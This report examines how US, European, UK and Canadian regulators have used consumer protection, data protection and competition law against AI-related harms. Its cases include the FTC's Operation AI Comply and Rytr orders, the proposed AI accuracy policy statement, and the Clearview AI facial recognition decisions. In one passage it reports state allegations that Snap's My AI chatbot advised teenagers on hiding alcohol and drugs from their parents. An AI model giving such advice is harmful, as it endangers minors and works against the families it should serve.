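# How well consumer, privacy and competition regulators have policed harms from AI

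## The laws, the regulators and how to judge their record

Public authorities have accused companies of selling artificial intelligence (AI) tools on false promises, collecting facial data and conversations without permission, exposing children to dangerous content, and using software to refuse people benefits or coordinate rents. Few countries had laws about AI when these complaints began. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and elsewhere have mostly relied on general consumer protection, data protection and competition laws. AI-specific laws, meaning laws or added provisions that deal with AI systems or their outputs, have come later and piecemeal.

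Officials disagree about whether the general statutes are enough. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he argued in September 2026 that this was not the time for new laws. He said government should first enforce the consumer protection and product liability law it has, and consider new powers only if that law falls short. Two months earlier, the Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and twenty colleagues had written to the FTC. They also held that existing law applies to AI, but defended the states' freedom to add their own laws, since Congress had not acted. Both positions depend on how well the older laws work in practice, and there are now enough cases to check.

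### The FTC and the state attorneys general

The FTC's main power comes from section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress deliberately kept the wording general because, as the FTC recalled in a 1980 letter to two senators, legislators thought any list of unfair practices would soon go out of date and leave loopholes. Section 5 therefore covers a chatbot maker just as it covers a furnace salesman, and the dispute in each case is over whether the conduct meets the test for unfairness or the test for deception.

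The FTC (1983) set out a three-part test for deception in a policy statement. First, a claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. Third, it must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The agency does not have to find anyone who was actually fooled, and it presumes that express claims, and claims about health or safety, are material. If a company aims a product at a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message, so it would judge a chatbot's advertising to teenagers by how an ordinary teenager would understand it. Small print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline.

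A practice can be unfair without any false statement. It must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or to competition. Under the 1980 letter, a risk to health or safety can count as substantial, and so can a small harm to a great many people, which suits cases about software with millions of users. Emotional harm ordinarily does not count, except in extreme cases with clear tangible injury, so the test is a poor fit for cases about chatbots on which people come to depend emotionally. Weighing the benefits is also difficult for a general-purpose tool, because its many harmless uses must be set against the harmful one. Deception tends to be easier to bring as a case because much of the evidence is the company's own advertising.

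How the tests apply to AI also depends on who is applying them. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which an AI company could deceive consumers by distorting its system's outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. According to *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026), false outputs would not necessarily raise a section 5 issue, but misrepresenting how likely they are could. The state attorneys general, who enforce very similar laws, read them differently. They replied that consumers may well expect companies to adjust outputs to comply with anti-discrimination law, and that developers may one day be able to prevent false outputs, so that failing to do so would be a design choice. They also rejected the FTC's suggestion that section 5 might override conflicting state AI laws, saying that only Congress or the courts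 can decide that.

An FTC investigation usually starts in private. If the agency has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, it can issue a complaint. The company can then settle by accepting a consent order, which binds it to terms without an admission of liability. Or it can fight the case before an administrative judge, then the Commission, then a federal appeals court. The agency can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction.

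Money is harder for the FTC to get. According to its overview of its powers (FTC, 2025), it can seek civil penalties mainly when a company has broken an existing order, or has knowingly broken a formal trade rule or certain other statutes. A first breach of section 5 alone brings no civil penalty. To recover consumers' losses after an administrative order, the agency has to sue separately and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

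State attorneys general have stronger powers here. Every state and the District of Columbia lets its attorney general sue over unfair or deceptive practices under state law, according to Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a set of law school materials, and attorneys general can act alone or in multistate coalitions. According to *State Attorneys General Powers and Responsibilities* (2021), the handbook of their national association, NAAG, most can demand documents and sworn answers before they sue, and some can order a business to stop a practice. Carter (2018), in *Consumer Protection in the States*, found that every state except Rhode Island allowed civil penalties for a first violation, in amounts from $1,000 to $50,000. Even small penalties add up quickly when a court counts each affected user as a separate violation.

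The state laws are uneven, though. Carter counted seven states with no broad ban on unfairness and three where the attorney general had to prove that a business acted knowingly or intentionally. Court rulings had left Michigan's and Rhode Island's laws covering almost no consumer transactions. Some of this has since changed. New York's FAIR Act now lets the state's attorney general sue over unfair and abusive conduct as well as deception, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's briefing *State Attorneys General Increase Investigations in Response to Perceived Federal Gaps*.

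### Data protection in Europe and Canada

The main tool in Europe is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It covers almost any commercial use of information about an identifiable person, including by companies outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Its drafters did not write it for AI, but it applies to much of the industry because developers train models on text and pictures of real people, and chatbots store what their users type.

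Every use of personal data needs one of six legal bases, such as consent or legitimate interests. Developers who train on public web data cannot ask millions of strangers for consent, so they tend to rely on legitimate interests, which requires them to weigh their own aims against the interests of the people concerned. Companies must also tell people how they use their data, even, with some exceptions, when they got it from another source. They must take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate, which becomes a problem when a chatbot falsely says that a real person committed a crime.

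If an online service relies on consent from a child under 16, a parent has to give or approve that consent, though member states may lower the age to 13. The law also restricts automated decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that software makes without meaningful human involvement. A company may make them only if a contract with the person requires it, a law permits it or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision is based on a contract or the person's agreement, the person can still insist that a human review it.

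National data protection authorities enforce these rules. An authority can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the core principles, the rules on legal basis or people's rights. The ceiling is €10 million or 2% for a second group of duties, which oddly includes the rule on children's consent. The United Kingdom kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, with the same percentages and fixed amounts of £17.5 million and £8.7 million. Authorities decide the amount below the ceiling, though the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, reminds them that each fine must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. An authority can also order a company to stop using the data, which may do more damage to an AI product than the fine.

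Under the one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. This lead authority investigates, drafts a decision and sends it to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the dispute persists, the Board settles it with a binding decision. In urgent cases another authority can take temporary measures on its own territory. The rule helps only companies with an establishment in the EU. Others can face every national authority separately, though opening an office in Dublin, for example, can move later cases to the Irish authority.

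Canada's federal privacy law for business, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), has similar rules but gives its regulator much weaker powers. It requires consent, and even with consent a company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. It applies to foreign companies that have a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, even if they have no office there. The federal privacy commissioner, who enforces the law, can only investigate, publish findings and make recommendations. The commissioner cannot fine anyone and must take a company to the Federal Court to get a binding order.

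The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) found that both companies had broken PIPEDA over sexualised images that the chatbot Grok made of real people. The commissioner recommended that they suspend the image tool until they demonstrated adequate safeguards. The companies disagreed with the findings and declined to suspend the tool, but accepted the other four recommendations. The commissioner could only record the matter as well-founded but not resolved, and keep monitoring it.

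### Two theories from competition law

Competition authorities have used two theories against AI products. The first is that rivals have made an agreement that restricts competition, for instance on prices. Rivals who each set their own prices break no law even if the prices end up alike, so an authority has to prove there was an agreement, which it may have to infer from conduct. Software makes that harder, because landlords who feed private data to the same program and follow its recommendations may never speak to each other. The authority then has to show that their shared use of the program amounts to an agreement.

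Abuse of dominance occurs when a single powerful company uses its position to shut out competitors. Size alone is lawful. The authority has to define a market, show that the company dominates it, and show that its conduct excludes rivals, as when the owner of a popular messaging service bars other companies' AI assistants from it. US law has a similar offence called monopolisation, which is generally harder to prove. The FTC can also pursue monopolisation under the FTC Act, because it can treat any breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, as an "unfair method of competition". In the EU, the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for abuse of dominance.

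### Five questions for every case

A headline about a fine or a settlement leaves out most of what one needs to judge the regulator, so the same five questions apply to each case:

1. Did the authority have jurisdiction over the company?
2. Did the statute cover the conduct?
3. Did the authority or a court establish a breach, or did the company only settle?
4. Did the order survive, and did the company obey it?
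5. Did the practice change in time to matter to the people it was harming?

One test of a regulator's record is whether its decisions survive. An Italian court annulled the national data protection authority's fine on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Even consent orders, which the company has agreed to, can be overturned. In December 2025 the FTC reopened and set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, after concluding that the original complaint had not described a breach of section 5.

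An invented case shows how a regulator can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Brightdesk, an Oregon company with no European office, sells a homework chatbot that French children use, and it trains its model on their conversations. The French authority has jurisdiction because Brightdesk serves people in France and has no lead authority elsewhere. The GDPR covers the conduct because the conversations are personal data. After fourteen months the authority finds that Brightdesk had no legal basis, fines it €3 million and orders it to delete the conversations. On appeal, a court upholds the finding but cancels the fine as disproportionate. Brightdesk deletes the conversations but keeps the model trained on them. The authority established jurisdiction, coverage and a breach, but the court overturned part of its order, and very little changed for the children, most of whom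 have moved on to another app. If Brightdesk had instead stopped the training three weeks after the authority's first letter, the children would have been much better off, even though the court would still have cancelled the fine.

### What enforcement records leave out

Enforcement records list only the cases that authorities brought. They omit harms that nobody reported and complaints that an agency dropped for lack of staff, so a short list can mean either that companies behaved well or that the regulator did little. The number of cases also depends on politics. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration and, where appropriate, to seek changes to orders that "unduly burden AI innovation". DiResta describes the policy since then as less enforcement over what AI products can do and continued enforcement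 over false claims about them. A fall in cases over what the products can do would therefore be poor evidence that the harm had become rarer.

Settlements are a weak guide to the law, because no judge has ruled on the regulator's theory and the terms bind only the company that signed. Under the FTC Act, the agency can seek penalties from other companies that knowingly copy a practice, but only if it has condemned that practice in a litigated proceeding. Even ten consent orders about the same kind of chatbot claim would not allow it to seek those penalties.

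Informal pressure is the hardest part of a regulator's record to see. The FTC does not normally disclose its investigations, and its 2026 inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR became known through press reports, according to Zweifel-Keegan. If a company quietly changes a product after a call from a regulator, there may be no public record of why, and the regulator gets no credit. Regulators can just as easily get too much credit, since a change that follows an order may have been caused by bad publicity, a private lawsuit or an app store's threat. Timing helps somewhat. A change made within days of a regulator's letter, before anyone has sued, is decent evidence that the letter worked, but a change made a year later, after several lawsuits, is not.

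## False claims about AI products: the FTC's cases since 2024

Since 2024 the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned what companies say when they sell AI. The best-known are five actions that the FTC (2024) announced on 25 September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. Four of them accused companies of making false promises about their own products. The fifth, which the agency has since withdrawn, accused Rytr of selling a tool that other people could use to deceive.

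DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to automated legal services, was the most typical AI company among the first four. It told customers that its chatbot could prepare "ironclad" legal documents, according to the FTC's *Operation AI Comply* (2024), a post on the agency's business blog. It also told small businesses that it could check their websites for legal violations and save them large legal fees. The FTC alleged that the service did not do what the company claimed, and that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, stop the misleading claims and tell certain subscribers about the case. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, supported the action. The order restricts DoNotPay's advertising, but the company can keep selling the chatbot if it describes it accurately.

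The other three companies, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine, sold online shops that they claimed would make easy money with the help of AI. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* recalls that FTC staff called these cases "oldies but not-so-goodies", and the agency could have brought much the same complaint against a business scheme that didn't involve AI. The losses were much larger than in the DoNotPay case. Ascend allegedly took at least $25 million from its customers, according to PPC Land's *FTC launches Operation AI Comply to combat deceptive AI claims and schemes*, and the FTC put FBA Machine customers' losses at more than $15.9 million.

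The headline sums in such cases can be much larger than what the sellers pay. When the sellers of a money-making scheme have already spent what they took, the FTC often accepts a judgment close to the full loss and suspends most of it. The sellers owe the suspended part only if they lied about their finances.

### From weapon scanners to "Active Listening"

The FTC kept bringing these cases after the sweep and the change of administration in January 2025. In November 2024 it accused Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. In 2022 one of the scanners missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. Evolv paid nothing, but it had to let certain schools cancel their contracts. The right to cancel was probably worth more to the schools than a small refund, since it let them stop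 relying on scanners they had bought because of those claims.

Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate at recognising AI-written text. The FTC alleged in 2025 that independent testing had put the figure at 53% for general writing, little better than chance. The company had to stop making claims it could not support and notify its customers, again without any payment. The agency also pursued more business schemes, suing Growth Cave, which sold online business programmes, and Air AI, which claimed that its software could replace human sales staff. According to the FTC, some of Air AI's customers had lost as much as $250,000.

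Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold local businesses a service called Active Listening. They said that its AI picked up conversations through phones, televisions and smart speakers, identified people who were about to buy something, and sent them advertisements. The service they described did not exist. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that customers instead received email lists that the firms had bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. The lists often did not match the areas the customers had paid for.

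The FTC (2026) announced settlements totalling $930,000 in May and finalised them in late August. Cox pays $880,000 and the other two firms pay $25,000 each, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Finalizes $930,000 Settlement Over ‘Active Listening’ Claims*, and the money goes to the businesses that bought the service. The FTC also alleged that the firms had falsely said consumers had agreed to the listening. The agency said the service would have broken the law even if it had worked as advertised, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Fines Cox Media Group Over Deceptive Ad Targeting Claims* (2026). But proving that a company secretly records people at home would have been much harder than showing that it sold email lists under a false description.

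### Rytr and the tool that wrote reviews

Rytr sold a package of 43 tools for writing emails, blog posts, song lyrics and other text. From April 2021, one of them drafted customer reviews. The user entered keywords or a product name, chose a tone, and received up to three drafts. A $29 monthly subscription allowed unlimited text. According to a Federal Register notice (2024) that sets out the settlement and the two dissents from it, 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 draft reviews, and 114 had each generated more than 1,000.

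Rytr had not lied to anyone itself, so the Commission's majority relied on the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine. It holds that a company that gives others the means to deceive the public can be liable as if it had deceived the public itself. The majority alleged that Rytr's draft reviews contained specific details the user had never supplied, which would almost certainly be false for anyone who posted them. It also alleged that the service was unfair because it could produce unlimited false reviews and had little or no legitimate use.

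Rytr settled. The order required no payment but banned the company from selling any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Most of the order's terms were to last 20 years. Rytr had already dropped its review tool by the time the FTC announced the case, so the ban mainly stopped it from bringing the tool back.

The majority's best evidence was the heavy users, since hardly anyone would have 10,000 honest reviews to write. Shoppers cannot easily tell a fake review from a real one, and an investigator who finds a fake may be unable to trace it to a particular writing tool. If the FTC had to find the published review first, it could seldom act against those who make fake reviews easy to mass-produce. The remedy was also fairly narrow, since Rytr could keep selling its other 42 tools.

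Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that the FTC had not alleged that anyone had posted even one of the drafts. It also had not said how long users took to produce them, which could have been months or years. She thought the majority had wrongly treated first drafts as finished reviews. A dog owner might, for example, see shedding mentioned in a draft review of a shampoo, remember that the dog had shed more since using it, and then correct the draft and post a more useful review. Holyoak also warned against using settlements to advance theories that a court would probably reject, because other companies study settlements and change their behaviour.

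Ferguson focused on the means-and-instrumentalities theory, which he traced to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that put false wool labels on its goods. The shops knew the labels were false, but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible. Later courts applied the idea to makers of punch boards for illegal lotteries. In these cases the product was either false in itself or had no honest use. Ferguson argued that when a product has both honest and dishonest uses, the FTC must show that the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use it to deceive, because otherwise the agency could prosecute the makers of pencils and printers.

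He had good support for that rule from copyright law, which had already dealt with a similar problem, and from the FTC's own rulemaking. The Supreme Court allowed the sale of Betamax video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses, but held file-sharing companies liable when they intended their users to infringe. Earlier in 2024, the FTC had added a knowledge requirement to a proposed rule on people who supply tools to impersonators, after commenters complained that the first version would catch innocent suppliers.

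The Commission made the Rytr order final on 16 December 2024, over both dissents. On 22 December 2025, with Ferguson now chairman, it voted 2–0 to set the order aside. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, this was the Commission's first action to carry out the AI Action Plan's instruction to review past orders. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely follows the dissents. It adds that because Rytr had broken no law, the original order protected nobody and "unduly burdens" innovation. The Commission named DoNotPay as the kind of case it would keep bringing.

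The dissenters were right about the complaint as the majority wrote it, because the FTC never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, what its customers did with the drafts. The FTC might have been able to allege this, since a company that sees one account produce 10,000 reviews has some reason to ask what they are for. A narrower complaint about those accounts might have met even Ferguson's test. No judge has ruled on the theory, because Rytr settled the case and later consented to the reversal.

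The reversal still affects what the agency can credibly threaten. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* expects the FTC to require evidence of consumer harm before it calls an AI product unfair. JD Supra's *Restrictions Imposed on Use of FTC “Means and Instrumentalities” Liability* points out that companies accused of supplying the means of deception can now quote the agency's own order in their defence. In October 2026, however, Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* contrasted Ferguson's dissent with the agency's newer position that companies are responsible for the actions of their AI agents.

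### The proposed statement on accuracy

Six months after it dropped the Rytr order, the FTC proposed a much broader use of deception law. Its draft policy statement of 1 July 2026 starts from the premise that companies advertise AI as a distillation of human knowledge that helps people solve problems. The FTC reasons that consumers therefore expect a system to pursue the goal they give it, as accurately as it can. In its view, a company that secretly steers the system towards another goal, such as an ideological one, breaks an implied promise.

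According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC accepts that developers have to balance accuracy against other aims, such as brevity and clarity, and that users sometimes ask for fiction. But it makes no exception for a company that steers its system to comply with state law. A developer that adjusts a job-screening model to meet a state's rules on algorithmic discrimination may, in the FTC's view, be deceiving the employers who buy it. The developer could avoid this by telling them clearly that the model puts other objectives ahead of the ones they would expect.

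The part about state law came from a White House executive order of December 2025, which gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The main target was Colorado's AI law, but the draft appeared nearly four months late, after the state had repealed and replaced that law. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, finds little real argument for overriding state laws. Congress did not say that the FTC Act displaces state AI laws, so the agency has to show a conflict. But a company can obey both laws by disclosing what it has done. That leaves only the claim that state law obstructs the purposes of Congress, a type of argument that Ferguson called "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

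Moriarty, who once advised the former FTC chair Lina Khan, also notes that the legal analysis covers claims about AI models, not the models' outputs. A company may build a chatbot with a political slant as long as it has not promised otherwise. But the FTC thinks nearly every AI company has promised otherwise by advertising its product as useful. In an earlier case, *International Harvester*, the Commission refused to treat a company's mere silence as deception because the idea would have had almost no limit. Moriarty thinks the draft comes close to treating silence that way. If selling an AI system implies that it has no hidden slant, it may also imply that the system keeps data secure or recommends products without regard to who paid. A later Commission could use the same reasoning for purposes that this one would dislike.

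Some of the sharpest criticism concerned free speech. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that a chatbot's answers are mostly non-commercial speech by its developer, and that the FTC has never policed the accuracy of such speech. The *Encyclopedia Americana* of 1922 promised accuracy, fairness and freedom from political prejudice, but the agency could not have enforced that promise without judging the encyclopedia's content. Its chairman declined to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced" in 2004 for the same reason. Szóka and colleagues also rely on the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Moody*, which held that it is not the government's job to correct the balance of private expression. They accept that the FTC can act when a chatbot recommends a product because of a hidden payment.

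This argument is persuasive for implied promises of neutrality, which nobody can test without deciding what a neutral answer would be. It is weaker where a company makes a specific claim about its own conduct. If a developer says it gives its model no political instructions, but its internal files contain such instructions, the FTC can prove the claim false without judging the model's answers.

Civil liberties groups also opposed the draft. In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, supported by eight other organisations, asked the FTC to withdraw it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did the same in Noble and Tsukayama's *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), which said that government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting*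 (2026) objected on more technical grounds that the FTC had misunderstood how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means for them.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was open for comment until 31 July 2026. A month later the official record still listed it as a proposal, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only set out how the agency interprets section 5, and a court could disagree.

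### Why the cases cluster around advertising

This section describes twelve complaints: the five from September 2024, one each against Evolv, Workado, Growth Cave and Air AI, and three over Active Listening. All except the one against Rytr rest mainly on what the seller told buyers.

In an advertising case, the FTC can show that a product advertised as 98% accurate scored 53% in a test, without having to explain how the software works or who is responsible for its output. Republicans and Democrats both support such cases. But most of the victims were customers who paid for something that did not work. The cases have done much less for people harmed by an AI product that works, or by one that somebody else bought. To help them, the FTC usually needs its power to act against unfair practices, which it used against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops.

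If a company claims that its AI system is safe, authorities can use the system's behaviour as evidence that the claim was deceptive. Utah, Texas and Arkansas have sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over its chatbot My AI. According to Moriarty, they allege that Snap called the chatbot safe and age-appropriate, although it would advise teenagers on hiding alcohol and drugs from their parents. The FTC also referred a complaint against Snap to the Department of Justice, but neither agency has published it. Ferguson dissented from the referral and said the complaint misread section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment.

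Even if the states win, their theory will work only against companies that advertise their chatbots as safe. The states would find it much harder to sue a competitor for deception if its chatbot gave teenagers the same advice but the company had never said anything about safety.

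## Facial recognition: Clearview AI and shops

Clearview AI, an American company, copies photographs from the web and sells police forces a way to search them by face. Deception law offers little to the people in its database, because most of them have never dealt with the company or seen its advertising. Data protection law suits their case much better, because it covers anyone whose information a company uses. Regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia have found that Clearview broke their data protection laws, but the company still has its database. Retail chains that scanned their customers' faces, however, have switched their systems off.

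### How Clearview's search works

*The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), a British Upper Tribunal ruling, gives the best public description of how Clearview's system works, based on what the company's general counsel told a lower tribunal. Clearview's programs copy pictures from public websites. They keep only those with faces, along with the web address, any caption and, for social media pictures, the name and description on the profile. An algorithm converts each face into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its features. Similar faces produce similar numbers, so the system can find likely matches quickly.

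A police officer uploads a photograph of the person they want to identify. The system converts that face into a vector too, compares it with the stored ones, and returns up to 120 pictures in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber circle a weaker one. The results do not show whether two pictures are of the same person, or how likely that is. But each result links to the page it came from, where the officer may find the person's name, job, friends or whereabouts. The algorithm scored above 99% in a US government accuracy test, although even a small error rate can matter in a database of this size.

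In October 2022 Clearview's database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. By June 2026 it held 60 billion, according to *60 miliard tváří*, an article by Vlačihová on a Czech technology site. Someone who has never joined a social network can end up in the database because a colleague posted pictures of the office party. Clearview's scrapers do not get past passwords, but some of its contractors' scrapers ignore the standard instruction that tells automated programs to keep away from a site. The company also stores what it collects indefinitely, as Justice Iyer noted in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026). Deleting a picture from Instagram therefore does not delete Clearview's copy.

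A photograph of a face is personal data under the GDPR. It becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow them to identify the person uniquely, as Clearview does when it converts faces into vectors. The GDPR bans the use of biometric data for identification unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. Another exception covers information that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. It fits Clearview badly, because other people post many of the pictures, and somebody who publishes a holiday photo has not published a numerical template of their face.

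### The decisions against Clearview

Regulators reached broadly the same conclusions about Clearview within about three years. In a typical decision, the UK data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that the company had no legal basis for using people's pictures, had not told them it was doing so, and had failed to respect their rights to see, correct or erase their data.

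| Place | Date of decision | Fine | Main orders | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | October 2021 | None | Stop collecting images of Australians and destroy those already held | Clearview dropped its challenge in 2023, and the regulator stopped pursuing the company in August 2024 |
| British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec | December 2021 | None | Stop offering the service there, stop collecting, delete | Courts upheld the first two orders; Clearview has sought further appeals |
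| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete, appoint an EU representative | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.55 million | Stop collecting, delete | Court of Appeal hearing in October 2026 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete | No known payment |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting, delete within two months | A further €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
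| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | Stop the violations, or pay up to €5.1 million more | Clearview filed no objection and called the decision unenforceable |

The four EU authorities have ordered Clearview to pay €95.7 million in total, including the French penalty for non-compliance. There is no public record of Clearview paying any of it. The company has not paid the British fine, which the ICO cannot collect until the appeals are over.

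Regulators have also ordered Clearview to delete data, but none has confirmed that the company removed its country's residents from the database. Clearview once let people in the UK ask it to stop using their pictures, but they had to know about the company and apply. In Canada, it told the privacy commissioners that it could not comply with their recommendation to delete data. The Australian regulator gave up its case without reporting that Clearview had complied, saying only that further action was not warranted.

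The authorities had some success in keeping Clearview out of their own markets. UK organisations ran 721 searches during a free trial between June 2019 and March 2020. Canadian police forces also tried the service, but Clearview withdrew from Canada during the investigation there. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the country's police SEK 2.5 million (about €250,000) for using the tool. Clearview has risked very little by staying out of these markets, but a European police force that buys searches now runs an obvious legal risk.

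### Four years on jurisdiction in the UK

By the time of the ICO's decision, Clearview had no office or customers in the UK. The GDPR still applies to a foreign company if its use of data is "related to" monitoring people's behaviour inside the territory it covers. But the regulation exempts activities outside the scope of EU law, and the UK version keeps a similar exemption. Clearview argued that it did not monitor anyone, and that in any case its work for foreign police was exempt.

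The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, held a three-day hearing on jurisdiction in November 2022 and apologised for taking almost a year to issue its decision. The judges thought that someone's height or name does not count as behaviour, but that a description that needs a verb usually does, such as where a person is, what they are doing or whom they are with. Clearview's search results often revealed such things, including whether people smoked, had children or had been arrested, so the police were monitoring behaviour when they used them. The judges thought Clearview was not monitoring anyone itself, because turning faces into numbers and sorting them does not reveal what people do. But the tribunal found that the law still applied to Clearview because its work was so closely connected with its clients' monitoring.

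Clearview still won because of the exemption. It gave evidence, which the ICO did not contradict, that all its clients were now foreign bodies doing law enforcement or national security work, or contractors for those bodies. The tribunal held that the regulation did not cover processing for such clients, and that the ICO had had no power to issue the fine or the order.

The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the result. They held that the exemption covers activities that EU member states have reserved to themselves, such as their own national security, and does not protect a private company merely because its customers are foreign governments. They also took a wider view of monitoring than the first tribunal, holding that a company can monitor people by automatically collecting and sorting their data so that somebody else can profile them later,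 even if no human is watching.

Clearview has a serious argument about foreign states. If the ICO can make it delete every British face, a Brazilian or American detective will lose leads because of a British decision, and courts are normally reluctant to interfere with another state's law enforcement. Clearview also says that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). But the Upper Tribunal's reading is more convincing. The order is addressed to a company that chose what to collect and whom to sell it to. The first tribunal accepted that nothing prevented Clearview from selling to commercial clients in the future. It also recognised that companies could easily escape the law if they could divide collection and monitoring between them, although it made this point only about monitoring, not about the exemption.

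The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19–21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, uses the written argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO in the case, to explain how the issues fit together. If the court finds that Clearview itself monitors behaviour, the company loses, because it claims no immunity for its own activities. The question about its foreign clients matters only if the clients do the monitoring. On that point, the charity argues that immunity belongs to states and that a private supplier cannot claim it.

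The court does not appear to have given judgment by early December 2026. Even if the ICO wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has not yet considered whether Clearview broke the law or whether the fine was too high. More than four years after the ICO's decision, the British courts are still deciding jurisdiction, the first of the five questions.

### The Canadian courts

The Canadian cases have gone further. The privacy commissioners of Canada, British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec investigated Clearview together and reported in February 2021 that it had broken the law in all four jurisdictions. Unlike the federal commissioner, the three provincial commissioners could issue binding orders, and they did so that December after Clearview refused to delete anything.

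Clearview challenged all three orders. In British Columbia, it argued that the province could not regulate a company that had left. Justice Iyer, writing for a unanimous Court of Appeal in February 2026, disagreed. The court found that Clearview had clearly done business in the province, because it marketed its service there until July 2020. A regulator can act on past conduct after a company leaves, just as a securities regulator can act against a fraudster who has moved away. The court held that Clearview's later scraping also gave the province jurisdiction, because the company kept collecting facial images of people in British Columbia through the internet.

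The company's other main argument was that the pictures were public. British Columbia's privacy law lets businesses use information from a "publication" without consent, and gives magazines, books and newspapers as examples. Clearview said this covered anything on an open website. The court thought it reasonable for the commissioner to read the exception more narrowly. Publishers and authors control what goes into a magazine, but users create most social media content, and they may later change or remove it. If every open web page were a publication, people would lose most of the control the law is meant to give them.

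Clearview also needed a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. It said it helped the police solve crimes. The commissioners answered that it was running a commercial service, and that the great majority of people in the database would never have anything to do with a crime. The data were also unusually sensitive, because a face rarely changes much and many of the faces belonged to children. The court found the commissioners' reasoning reasonable.

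Alberta's courts have been more sympathetic to Clearview on free expression. In May 2025 a judge upheld the provincial commissioner's order but also found parts of the province's privacy law unconstitutional, according to the law firm Torkin Manes. The judge was concerned that a consent rule with such a narrow exception would also apply to ordinary search engines, which routinely copy personal information from public websites. That is a fair criticism of the statute, but the order against Clearview stood because a company that may lawfully collect public information still needs a reasonable purpose for using it.

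None of these cases is finished. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada in April 2026 to hear the British Columbia case. The application was still undecided in June, according to the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). In Alberta, the privacy commissioner's *Judicial Reviews* page (OIPC Alberta, 2021, since updated) listed an appeal for 9 October 2026, and no result appears to be public. In Quebec, there was no ruling on the merits by April 2026, according to Davidson and Ariganello's *Scraping The Surface* (2026).

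Clearview may also be able to comply by doing very little. The British Columbia order requires it to make its "best efforts" to stop collecting people's data and to delete what it has. Clearview argued that this was too vague to enforce, but the court said that the wording was normal in privacy cases and that Clearview had made it necessary. When the commissioner asked why Clearview could not take the steps it had agreed to take for residents of Illinois, the company said that it could not, without giving a reason.

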